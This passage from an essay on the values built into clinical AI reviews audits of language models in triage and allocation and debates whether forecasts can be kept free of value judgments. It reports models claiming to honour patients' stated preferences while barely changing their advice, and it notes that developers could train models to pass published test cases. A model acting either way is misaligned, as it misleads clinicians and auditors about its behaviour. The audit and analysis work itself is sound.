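The physicians were a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres and willing to work an hour unpaid. American doctors are also trained to give patients' choices a lot of weight, so a panel from another country might have made different models look unusual. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and their tags and was also one of the models tested, but physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed and edited nearly half of the rest.

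The method also doesn't separate values from forecasts, as with Dr. Reed and Dr. Moss. The newborn's case gives no probabilities, so the method could attribute different values to two physicians or two models that differ only in how much disability they expect.

The choice of cases matters as well. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with VALUEPRISM, tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. Every model favoured justice. When one of the two options stood for justice, the models picked it 57% to 70% of the time, a higher rate than for any other principle. Claude 4 Sonnet was near 69%, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's share for justice in VALUEPRISM was 5.1%. The models and measures differ, so the two numbers don't contradict each other, but reading only one of the studies would give the wrong idea of how Claude models treat justice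 in general.

The models mostly chose the kind of justice that Zhao and colleagues label equality. They define it as the question of whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it uses up a disproportionate share of a limited budget, so a model that "favours equality" in this sense may be refusing a child a $2 million drug.

Zhao's team also reports that models favoured autonomy and beneficence more when an individual or a medical team decided, and justice when a committee did. But the researchers didn't test the same case with different decision-makers, and nearly all the cases with a justice option involved a committee. Of the GPT models' answers to cases with that option, 324 were for cases with a committee and 33 for all the others. The models may have been responding to the committee or to the kind of problem that committees get.

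### One model in place of many doctors

Suppose physicians split 60 to 40 on a case like the newborn's, and 1,000 families face it. About 600 families hear one recommendation and 400 the other. A family that doubts the advice can ask a second doctor and may well get a different answer. If every hospital uses the same language model, all 1,000 families hear the same recommendation, and asking again doesn't change it. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture. It can arise even if the model's values would be reasonable for one doctor among many, because they become the values of the whole system.

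The present arrangement isn't obviously better. The recommendation a family hears depends largely on who is on duty, not on what the family cares about. In a ventilator shortage, a hospital would want similar patients to get similar treatment, which is what crisis protocols were meant to achieve. Uniformity seems to me a fault only when nobody has agreed to the rule applied to everyone.

Chandak's team suggests consulting several models with different profiles. The 12 models varied about as much as the 25 physicians, so such a panel could offer a range of views. Somebody would still have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers.

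### When patients say what they want

When a single patient seeks advice, variety among advisers matters less if each one responds to what the patient wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using two cases drawn from the notes of American Medicaid patients, one about cancer care and one about chest discomfort. Four models saw each case once with no stated preferences and 12 times with an added sentence in which the patient stated a preference, such as for the safest option or the longest possible life, for a total of 104 trials. The models also rated how aggressive their recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

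With no stated preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. In every trial with a preference, the models reported that they had acknowledged the patient's values. But the ratings moved by only 0.5 points on average for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1, with the other two in between. Basu's index divides the shift by 4, the largest possible on the scale, which gives 13% to 27%. (The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, apparently because it divides by 4 twice.)

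The models' perfect record of acknowledging patients' preferences means little, because the prompt told them to take stated preferences into account and to fill in a field saying whether they had. It is also unclear whether the ratings moved too little. DeepSeek-R1's rating started at 3, so it could move by at most 2 points in either direction, and the average shift of 1.1 was more than half of that. Some stated preferences, such as a wish to hear all the options, gave a model no reason to recommend more or less aggressive treatment. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same test whether or not they prefer low-cost care.

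The direction of the shifts is more informative. Eight of the 12 statements clearly called for either more or less aggressive care. DeepSeek-R1 shifted in the direction called for on all eight, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on six, and Gemini 3 Pro on five. This is a pilot study, with two cases, one run of each and no clinician checking the ratings. Basu intended it as a first step towards published labels of models' values.

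VALUEPRISM offers some support from a different kind of test, in which Chandak's team rewrote value-laden details in the cases. For example, a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other. Three leading models, including GPT-5.2, departed from their usual answer in 23% of these trials, compared with 3% when the team repeated the original case. The models responded to the changes, but most of their answers stayed the same. Other details in the cases may have justified many of those answers.

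On average, the models' explanations mentioned 86% of the principles at stake on the two sides of a case. A reader could easily conclude from such a balanced discussion that the decision was close, even when the model would have recommended the same thing ten times out of ten.

### When only the patient's identity changes

Other audits keep the medical facts fixed and change who the patient is. The largest, by Omar and colleagues (2025), collected more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models. According to the summary in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026), labels describing patients' social and demographic background changed the models' recommendations about triage, tests and treatment without a clinical reason.

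In October 2025, Gandhi and Balas tested allocation directly by asking a version of GPT-5 to make 30,618 choices between two patients who both needed a scarce service, such as a fast specialist appointment or a place in a home monitoring programme. They told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. The table shows the estimated chance that the model would choose the first patient in each comparison, where 50% means no preference.

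| Comparison | Chance of choosing the first patient |
|---|---|
| Indigenous or White | 80.7% |
| Black or White | 66.3% |
| Woman or man | 56.8% |
| Unemployed or hourly worker | 47.4% |
| Aged 90 or aged 60 | 41.1% |
| Major donor to the hospital or non-donor | 32.0% |
| High-status professional or hourly worker | 30.5% |

Hospitals have often been accused of favouring donors and other important people, but this model disfavoured them. A prioritarian might defend some of the pattern as help for groups that have been treated badly. But the model also slightly disfavoured the unemployed, which doesn't fit that defence. And only 2% of the clinicians in Heydari's survey would have let race count at all. The results on age are just as hard to match to a principle. If younger people deserve priority because they have had less of life, a patient of 30 should be preferred to one of 60, but the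 model showed no clear preference between them.

The design probably exaggerates these effects. The two patients were equal on every medical factor, and the model couldn't choose at random or refer the case to a person, so any small leaning could decide the outcome. Even the order of the patients had a large effect, with the model choosing the first one 76.6% of the time. The same leanings might matter much less when one patient is plainly sicker. In the UT Southwestern study of emergency triage, where one patient was going to get worse, race had no consistent harmful effect.

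The wording of a patient's description can also affect a model's accuracy. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote patients' descriptions to change their gender or make them sound more emotional or less certain. In cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and a small DeepSeek model lost 14.2. These are older models, and newer ones may be steadier. Colourful language is no reason to give a patient different advice, so this is an error to fix rather than a value judgment.

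### Tests closer to crisis triage

None of Gandhi and Balas's seven scenarios involves a ventilator or an intensive care bed, and no published audit seems to have tested a current model on a ventilator protocol like Pittsburgh's. The nearest equivalent is an older study, *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024), which gave six models 87 patient descriptions from training materials for mass-casualty incidents. The mass-casualty protocol sorts patients into four groups, and those unlikely to survive get only comfort care.

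Kirch's team treated the protocol's answers as correct, so they counted it as a mistake when a model tried to save a dying patient. Someone who rejects the protocol's priorities might call that a moral disagreement. The commercial models mostly erred by giving patients too much care, and the two open models by giving too little. Such a test can show whether a model follows a rule that people have already chosen, but not which rule it would follow if nobody supplied one.

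A sample output in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) suggests what might happen then. A model had to divide its support among three candidates for a kidney. It gave 0.8 to a 50-year-old, 0.2 to an 80-year-old and nothing to a 90-year-old, citing the youngest candidate's longer life expectancy. One example can't establish a pattern, but the model cited a criterion that Tennessee and Utah removed from their ventilator protocols as unfair to disabled people.

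### Asking a model a thousand times

Defenders of language models can use much of this evidence to argue that hidden values are less worrying in a model than in a doctor, because they are easier to find. Chandak's team collected 6,000 answers from 12 models in six days, but needed more than five months to get 1,250 from physicians. Gandhi and Balas could vary eight facts about a patient in thousands of combinations, whereas a doctor would soon have noticed what they were testing.

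The data in VALUEPRISM were enough to show that 10 of the 12 models, but only 11 of the 25 physicians, weighted the four principles unequally. A hospital can test a model before it affects any patient, which it can't do with the doctors it already employs.

If a model gives the same answer to a question a thousand times, the repetition shows that it is consistent, but not why it chose that answer. Learning more requires different questions, and an auditor will find only the leanings that those questions test.

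An audit also can't show where a leaning came from. A model that gives autonomy little weight may have learned to do so from medical texts written when doctors expected obedience, or from raters who preferred firm advice. Or the instruction to answer as an experienced physician may have made its answers more directive. All three causes would lead to the same recommendations, but they call for different remedies. An outsider can change the instruction and ask again, but only the developer can compare the model before and after it was trained on the ratings. Gandhi and Balas therefore decline to attribute their findings to any one stage of training.

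Results may not carry over to other settings either. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's earlier test with an asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models got the urgency right every time when they could answer in their own words, but at most 24% of the time when they had to answer with a single letter. Two Claude models showed no such drop. The studies by Zhao's team and by Gandhi and Balas both forced a choice in a fixed format, so a hospital whose staff type ordinary questions into a chat window might see different leanings.

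Audits also go out of date. In July 2026, Chandak's team reran the 50 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. Autonomy's share doubled to 12.0%, justice's fell from 14.2% to 5.9%, and the model's usual recommendation changed in 6 of the 50 cases. Its distance from the physicians was 0.141, just inside the range that GPT-5.2 had fallen outside six months earlier.

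## Can the factual and ethical parts be separated in principle?

An audit can reveal which way a model's recommendations lean, but each recommendation still combines a forecast with a preference. A hospital could try to avoid this by using a model that only forecasts and letting people supply the preferences. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether even forecasting can be free of value judgments, at first using vaccines and belt buckles as examples and more recently machine learning. A useful test case is a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die within 28 days.

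### The case for separation

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers now usually read this as the logical point that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone should do. Suppose the 28-day model gives one patient a 30% risk of death and another a 60% risk. Concluding that the first patient should get the last ventilator requires a further premise, such as that ventilators should go to whoever is most likely to survive, and no amount of hospital data can supply it. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, accepts the gap between is and ought while arguing that scientists need values to do their work.

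The American medical ethicist Robert Veatch made a similar argument about doctors in *Generalization of Expertise* (1973). He criticised the common assumption that whoever knows most about the facts of a decision also knows best what to decide. An intensive care doctor can estimate a patient's chance of survival far better than the patient can, but medical training doesn't make the doctor an authority on whether a 5% chance is worth three weeks on a ventilator. A doctor who has seen what those weeks are like has an advantage over a patient who hasn't, but that advantage is more knowledge of the facts, which the doctor can share. Many clinicians in Heydari's survey also chose against their own preferred policy, so they don't seem especially good at the ethical part of the decision.

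Decision analysis makes this separation by estimating probabilities and utilities in separate steps. Yu and colleagues describe several ways of measuring a utility. One is the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between t years in poor health and a gamble with probability p of t years in normal health and probability 1 − p of death. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference. If normal health counts as 1 and death as 0, the utility of the poor health is that value of p. In the time trade-off, the person says how many healthy years would be as good as a longer time in poor health. Someone who finds 8 healthy years as good as 10 years with damaged lungs gives life with damaged lungs a utility of 0.8.

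That 0.8 doesn't depend on how likely lung damage is, so a better forecast wouldn't change it. Nor would the forecast change if the person came to care about different things. Yu's team acknowledges that people's answers shift with the wording of the question, that a survey average may not fit an individual patient, and that every voting method for combining preferences has limits. In a shortage, somebody also has to weigh one patient's utilities against another's. But these are problems with measuring and combining utilities, and they don't make the probabilities depend on utilities.

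Under this division, the 28-day model only estimates the risk, say 60%, and a hospital board or a legislature decides what to do at that level. The board could change its threshold during a surge without retraining the model. A disability group wouldn't need to know any statistics to object to the threshold, and a statistician could correct the forecast without taking a position on disability.

### Does reporting a probability avoid value judgments?

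Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't hand over all the value judgments in this way. Later philosophers called this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when accepting a claim that goes beyond the evidence. The argument has four premises and a conclusion, each with a counterpart in the 28-day model.

| Rudner's argument | The 28-day model |
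|---|---|
| Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses | The developers accept that the model is accurate |
| Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis | They tested it on 5,000 past patients, and future patients may differ |
| Accepting a hypothesis therefore means deciding that the evidence is strong enough | They have to decide whether 5,000 patients are enough |
| How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be | 5,000 may be plenty for planning staff shifts but too few for taking away a ventilator |
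| So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments | The developers make one when they release the model |

Rudner's own examples came from factories. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner claimed that nobody can accept a hypothesis on incomplete evidence without deciding, deliberately or by habit, how much a mistake would matter.

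Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis that the batch is safe leaves open who will receive it, so no single decision to accept or reject it can suit both uses. Jeffrey suggested that scientists should only report how probable the hypothesis is and let the people who use the vaccine weigh the consequences.

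The suggestion fits the 28-day model well. A 70% risk of death may be enough reason to offer a patient a talk with the palliative care team, but far from enough to take away the patient's ventilator. Software that displays the 70% lets staff use a different threshold for each decision, whereas displaying "will not survive" would apply one threshold to both.

But Rudner had already considered the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. A scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, which could also be a mistake. If the figure comes from 200 similar patients, of whom 140 died, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 76%. If the hospital withholds ventilators from patients whose risk is above 75%, the developers have to decide whether 200 patients are enough or whether to wait for more data. They could report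 the range as well, but they would still have to accept the hypothesis that the range is correct.

Douglas writes that Rudner's critics never addressed this point, but Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, finds an answer in Jeffrey's paper. Jeffrey's answer is that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a further hypothesis about that confidence. Someone who is 70% sure it will rain hasn't first accepted a hypothesis about how sure they are. Johnson notes that real scientists fall well short of the ideal reasoner this reply assumes, but that a computer program might come closer.

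Jeffrey's answer works better for a person's beliefs than for a product. Even if the program only calculates 70%, somebody has to decide that this version, fitted to these records, is good enough for a hospital to use, and that decision is an acceptance in Rudner's sense. Jeffrey didn't find the probability-only view fully satisfactory either. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion in a different way for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. A triage model is closer to public advice than to private belief because its results will affect many strangers.

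Limiting a model to probabilities keeps out fewer value judgments than it first seems to, but it still keeps out many. Choosing to release a model that estimates a patient's risk at 70% involves judging how much error is tolerable, but not whether patients with that risk deserve a ventilator. Most of the disputes over crisis protocols were about who deserves treatment.

### Choices made along the way

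Douglas extends Rudner's argument from the final result to the steps before it. In a study published in 1978, researchers fed rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Classifying too many doubtful slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needless regulation, while classifying too few could leave people exposed to it. Douglas argues that when a slide is ambiguous, a responsible scientist has to consider which mistake would be worse, so values influence even what looks like raw data.

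The 28-day model also has doubtful cases. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients died within 28 days, 700 were alive on day 28, and 100 moved to other institutions where nobody could trace them. If the developers count the missing patients as alive, mortality is 20%. If they count them as dead, it is 30%, and if they leave them out, it is 200 / 900, or about 22%. Under a protocol that favours likely survivors, the lowest figure would make future patients of this kind more likely to get ventilators, and the highest would make them less likely to.

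Publishing all three figures works well for one choice but is hard to extend to many. Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, describe a recent defence of value-free science along these lines by the philosopher Gregor Betz, who argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully. But ten such choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions of the model, and somebody would have to pick the few that a triage officer has time to look at. Douglas adds that scientists often can't say how uncertain they are. For example, epidemiologists rely on death certificates that are sometimes wrong about the cause of death, and for some rare cancers nobody knows how often they are wrong.

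How much Douglas's argument matters depends on the label. Douglas grants that values may play little or no part when there is hardly any uncertainty, and there is hardly any about whether a patient still in the hospital is dead on day 28. The cause of death and whether a patient would have lived with longer treatment are much less certain. A developer who predicts death by day 28 therefore faces fewer of the value-laden choices Douglas describes than one who predicts "death from respiratory failure", though the simpler label may be less useful.

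### Error costs in training

In machine learning, values can directly affect how a model is trained. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, considers models that sort cases into two classes, such as cancer and no cancer. Developers often weight the two kinds of error differently before training, because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. They can't derive these error weights from the data, and different weights produce different models from the same records. Karaca therefore concludes that social values are part of building such a model as well as using it. This conflicts with Jeffrey's view that scientists can leave judgments about the seriousness of errors to others.

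The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the developers of the 28-day model treat a missed death as c times as bad as a false alarm. The loss is then −c ln q for a patient who died and −ln(1 − q) for one who survived, where q is the model's output. Among patients whose real risk is p, the average loss is smallest when

q = cp / (cp + 1 − p)

With c = 1, the output equals the real risk. With c = 5, a patient with a 20% risk gets an output of 56%. A doctor who read that 56% as a probability would be badly misled, because it also reflects the cost ratio.

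But the developers can remove the cost ratio. An output above 50% in the weighted model corresponds to a real risk above 1 / (1 + c), which is about 17% when c = 5. If they trained with equal costs and reported the plain probability, the hospital could flag the same patients by using a 17% threshold. So Karaca's argument applies most strongly to models that output only a yes or a no. If a model outputs accurate probabilities, its developers can leave the choice of cost ratio to others.

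Real models get some of them wrong, and then somebody has to decide which errors matter. Suppose half the patients have a 10% risk of death and half have an 80% risk. Model X gives the two groups 10% and 60%, and model Y gives them 1% and 80%. Two common measures of accuracy disagree about which model is better:

| | Model X (10% and 60%) | Model Y (1% and 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.129 |
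| Average logarithmic loss (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Sending patients home if their risk is under 5% | Safe | Sends home the group with a 10% risk |
| Withholding ventilators if the risk is over 75% | Treats the group with an 80% risk | Follows the rule |

The logarithmic loss penalises Y heavily for being nearly certain that patients would live when a tenth of them died. No fact about the patients determines which measure is right. A developer who knows what the hospital will use the model for can choose sensibly between X and Y, but that means considering how bad particular mistakes would be, which Jeffrey wanted to leave to the user.

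Karaca argues that once somebody has chosen the test data and the measure of accuracy, checking the model's predictions against the recorded outcomes is purely factual and free of social values. Karaca also says that Douglas's account exaggerates the role of values. That seems right, since X's squared error is 0.145 regardless of anyone's views on triage.

### Is every assumption a value judgment?

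Johnson argues more broadly that algorithms used for real decisions can't be free of values, even in principle. One of Johnson's arguments starts from another of Hume's problems, the problem of induction. Past cases never guarantee anything about future ones, and many different models can fit the same data, so developers need further assumptions to choose between them. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, points out that it isn't enough to assume the future will resemble the past, because it could do so in indefinitely many ways.

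Two versions of the 28-day model could fit the records equally well but give different results for a 30-year-old with cerebral palsy and pneumonia, because the records contain hardly anyone like that. Developers might prefer the version with the simpler formula. Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, argues that even a preference for simplicity can carry social values. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had ignored average differences in metabolism between the sexes, and about 20 years later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should. Johnson attributes the error to researchers valuing simplicity and treating men's bodies as the standard.

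The Ambien case is good evidence that social attitudes can shape a scientific assumption. But the assumption was also false, and measurements of women's blood could have corrected it without anyone first agreeing about equality. Values may explain why nobody checked, but they wouldn't have changed the measurements. A simple formula that misjudges patients with cerebral palsy would be wrong in the same way.

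Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) makes a related objection to the argument from underdetermination, which starts from the fact that the data don't single out one model. Beliefs about the world can help choose among the models the data leave open. In 1989, for example, researchers designed a neural network for reading handwritten digits around the assumption that a shape means the same thing when it moves slightly across the page. That was a belief about images, and they used it to make the network more accurate. Likewise, a developer might assume that the risk of death changes smoothly with age because bodies tend to work that way. Even if that assumption is wrong, it isn't a moral view. Sterkenburg adds that if Hume was right that nothing ultimately justifies induction, moral values wouldn't justify it either.

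Sterkenburg still agrees with Johnson that purely factual considerations never settle everything. Developers choose some settings because the calculations would otherwise take too long, and the evidence doesn't determine which measure of accuracy they use. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical reasons belong with ethical and social values. This matters for triage because choosing a faster method is a different kind of judgment from giving younger patients priority, even if neither follows from the data. Sterkenburg also sets aside Rudner's argument from inductive risk, so the criticism of Johnson's reasoning about underdetermination doesn't refute it.

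Johnson has a stronger case on fairness. The example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Researchers have proved that three reasonable standards of fairness generally can't all hold at once: that a score means the same risk in each group, that each group has the same rate of false positives, and that each has the same rate of false negatives. The 28-day model would have the same problem. Suppose it sorts patients into those with a 10% risk and those with a 60% risk, and both figures are exactly right in two groups of 1,000:

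| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored at 60% | 200 | 600 |
| Deaths in the whole group | 200 | 400 |
| Survivors whom the model had scored at 60% | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Deaths among patients scored at 10%, as a share of all deaths | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

If the hospital denies ventilators to everyone at 60%, it will turn away four times as large a share of the potential survivors in group 2. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and no further data will help. Since every forecast in the table is correct, the disagreement is over what to do with the forecasts, as Hume and Jeffrey would expect.

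Johnson replies that relatively few systems only make forecasts. Most machine learning programs sort people into categories or automate a decision, and judges who see a COMPAS score tend to be swayed by it even though the score isn't meant to decide the case. A hospital that wants to rely on the probability-only view would have to show staff the probability, keep the threshold separate, and check that staff don't treat 60% as a decision.

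### "Futile", "frail" and "benefit"

We have assumed so far that one can state in neutral words what the model predicts, but some philosophers doubt that this is always possible. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage and brutality "thick", meaning that they depend on the facts of a case and also give people a reason to act. Thin concepts, such as good and right, evaluate without describing much.

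John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that one may not be able to remove the evaluation from such a concept and keep a description that picks out the same cases. The cases may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise without understanding why people care about them. Hilary Putnam's example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) is "cruel". It can't simply mean "causing great suffering", because surgeons before anaesthetics caused great suffering and usually weren't cruel.

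A model trained on thousands of cases that doctors have labelled futile or not futile may apply the word to new cases much as they would, without caring about anything. This need not prove McDowell wrong, because the labels came from people who understood the point of the word, and the model's use of it would depend on their value judgments. If a new treatment changed what was worth attempting, the model would keep applying the old pattern until the doctors relabelled the cases.

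Other philosophers think the parts can be separated. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, in *From Thick to Thin* (2009), analyse thick concepts as a thin evaluation combined with a description that is only partly filled in. For example, calling an act brutal might mean that it is wrong because of some features to do with violence, without specifying which. Pekka Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), argues that the evaluation usually isn't part of a word's meaning, and that speakers normally convey it but the context can cancel it. The three words that caused trouble in triage give different results.

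"Frail" fits Väyrynen's view best. A doctor can say without contradiction that a patient is frail and should therefore go first. Two assessors could give a patient the same score on the Clinical Frailty Scale and still disagree completely about who should get a bed. Frail patients' low priority came from the British guideline, not from the word.

"Futile" fits Elstein and Hurka's analysis. It means roughly that a treatment would achieve too little to be worth giving, without specifying how little is too little. A hospital can split the word into a forecast, such as a survival chance below 1%, and a judgment that 1% is too low to justify the treatment. McDowell could reply that no fixed cut-off will match what thoughtful doctors would call futile in every new case. A doctor might, for example, continue hopeless treatment for a day so that a daughter can arrive in time, and reasonably deny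 that the extra day was futile. McDowell would have a fair point about the word, but a public triage rule needs a cut-off that people can check. If no cut-off captures what "futile" means, it is better to leave the word out of the rule.

"Benefit" is the hardest of the three terms to separate into factual and ethical parts. "This treatment will benefit her, but it won't do her any good" sounds like a contradiction, so the evaluation can't be cancelled as it can with "frail", and little description would remain without it. Massachusetts told hospitals to consider the "magnitude of benefit" without telling them what to measure. The British transplant service specified a measure by defining benefit as extra days alive within five years. A model can predict those days without making a value judgment, but choosing that definition is a value judgment, and calling the prediction "benefit" makes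 it easy to forget that somebody chose the five-year limit.

McDowell and Putnam may well be right about how people use words like "benefited", but a developer can still do without most of them. The label can be "alive on day 28" instead. The replacement always leaves something out. For example, this label counts a patient who is alive but unconscious on day 28 as a success. The developer can add another column for consciousness, and people can then argue about how much weight to give it.

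### Influence, removal and identification

People often conflate the claims that values influence a model, that nobody can remove those values, and that nobody can identify them. The arguments above support these claims to very different degrees.

| Argument | Values influence the model | Nobody can remove them | Nobody can identify them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose to build it, for a purpose | Yes | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |
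| Rudner: somebody has to accept it as good enough | Yes | Yes, from the decision to release or rely on it | Doesn't follow |
| Douglas: data require uncertain choices | Yes | Yes, where the uncertainty is real and errors have costs | Doesn't follow |
| Karaca: training requires error costs | Yes | Yes for yes-or-no outputs, less so for probabilities | Doesn't follow |
| Johnson: many models fit the same data | Often | Only if factual beliefs can't fill the gap | Doesn't follow |
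| McDowell: some concepts don't come apart | Yes, if the label uses one | Only while the label uses one | Partly |
| Different beliefs and values can produce the same choices | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow | Yes, from the choices alone |

The claim that values influence models is easy to establish but not very informative. Sterkenburg, following the philosopher Zina Ward, distinguishes values that cause a choice from values that serve as reasons for it, and notes that the causal claim is trivially true of any model because somebody decided to start the project. Rudner had already dismissed arguments of this sort as too weak. Ratti and Russo add that a choice can also promote a value nobody had in mind. For example, a developer may measure survival at 28 days only because other studies did, but the model will then count a patient who dies on day 35 as a survivor, and a hospital that relies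 on it will give weight to very short extensions of life.

The claim that nobody can remove the values from a model is only partly true. Developers have to decide when a model is accurate enough, but if it only predicts each patient's survival, they don't have to decide whether a 30-year-old should be treated before an 80-year-old. A hospital told only that "all models are value-laden" still doesn't know whether its own model contains a disputed view about age or just a preference for fast software.

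The philosophers who argue most strongly that values are unavoidable mostly assume that people can identify them. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments, which they would otherwise make "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". Douglas rejects the value-free ideal partly so that people will discuss these choices openly. Karaca points out that nobody may be able to follow how a large neural network arrived at its millions of internal numbers, but that before training began, people chose its data, its label and how much weight to give each kind of error, and others can investigate those choices.

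Such an investigation needs the developers' records, or at least their cooperation. Someone who has only the model's outputs is in the same position as someone who has only the admission records of Dr. Reed and Dr. Moss. The developer who counted the 100 untraceable patients as alive could disclose that in a sentence, but an outsider who saw only the low forecasts could not tell whether they came from that choice or from a real improvement in survival.

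## Can the values be stated before a system is used?

Developers can explain their choices most easily while they are making them, so a hospital should ask about a system's values before using it. The hospital could ask for a label that discloses how the system tends to resolve conflicts between values, a formula whose weights anyone can read, or a setting that lets users choose the values.

### A label for values

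Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues proposed such a label in *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026). It is called "Values In the Model", or VIM, and is based on the nutrition label on food. Kohane, who had earlier tested language models on pairs of patients, led the work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

Goldberg's team gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. One system, shaped by a hospital that is paid for each service, recommends an MRI scan. Another, tuned by an insurer, recommends physiotherapy and waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation on medical grounds, so someone who sees only one can't tell whose interests it serves.

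Developers would fill in part of the label by stating whether they had built the system to take a particular side. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of cases in which values conflict. In one such case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and doctors must decide whether to feed her through a tube against her will. Clinicians split 47% to 53% on whether her autonomy or the danger to her mattered more, and 14 language models also disagreed. The label would show which values a system tends to favor and whether patients, clinicians or insurers most often gave the same answers, but not which answers were right.

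Basu explains that the label would separate values about allocating resources from values about the care of one patient. For crisis triage, the most useful entry might be how often a system ranks the patient with the better chance of survival above the one who could gain more years of life.

Audits such as VALUEPRISM could supply some of the entries, but one line per model wouldn't be enough. In Basu's pilot study, GPT-5.2 rated its own advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, before anyone stated a preference. There was only one case of each kind, so the difference may reflect the patients more than the specialties. Basu also told the model to disclose its default values before and after reading a patient's preferences. With that instruction, its ratings moved in the expected direction for five of eight preferences instead of four, which could easily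 be chance.

Nobody has yet agreed to run the scheme. Basu reports that the people who proposed it found no organisation with the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The organisation would also need to be independent of the companies whose products it tests. OpenAI partly funded VALUEPRISM, which included one of its models, though the unflattering result for GPT-5.2 suggests that the funding did little to bias the study in OpenAI's favour.

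The testers would also have to decide whether to publish their cases. Chandak and colleagues have released their cases and code, so anyone can check the work, but developers can also train a model to do well on those cases. Goldberg's team wants to replace the cases regularly and to keep logs of what systems recommend in real use.

### What developers can't disclose

Philosophers of science have debated how much disclosing a developer's values can achieve. One argument rests on the difference between the values that influenced a developer's choices and the effects those choices will have on things people value. Asking developers for their reasons is a fairly good way to find out what they were trying to do. A developer who picked "alive on day 28" as the label can explain why, and others can object.

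Stating values on a label works less well for errors nobody expected. The developers of the software in Obermeyer's study would probably have written that it found patients who needed help, because they hadn't realised that predicted costs were a poor measure of need.

A model can also learn a shortcut that its developers never considered. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that lesions photographed next to a ruler were more likely to be malignant. Its developers had not chosen to treat rulers as evidence, so they could not have disclosed this in advance. A triage model might likewise learn that patients whose relatives phone the ward tend to survive, and so favour people with attentive families.

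The VIM label partly addresses this argument because it includes tests as well as developers' statements. But someone has to think of a problem before writing a case to test for it, and the published cases might never mention a phone call.

### Published weights for donor lungs

The American system for allocating donor lungs goes further than a label by including its values in the formula that ranks patients. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* reports that 3,710 people joined the waiting list in 2024 and that surgeons transplanted 3,340 donor lungs. Since March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national allocation rules, has ranked candidates by a Composite Allocation Score. OPTN (2021) planned this as the first of several scores to replace hard boundaries between classes of patients.

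To choose the weights, researchers first worked out the weights the old rules implied. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) fitted a statistical model of choices to past rankings of patients. This resembles inferring doctors' values from their decisions, but is much easier, because the rankings came from a computer program applying written rules, whereas doctors' decisions may also reflect mistaken beliefs about patients.

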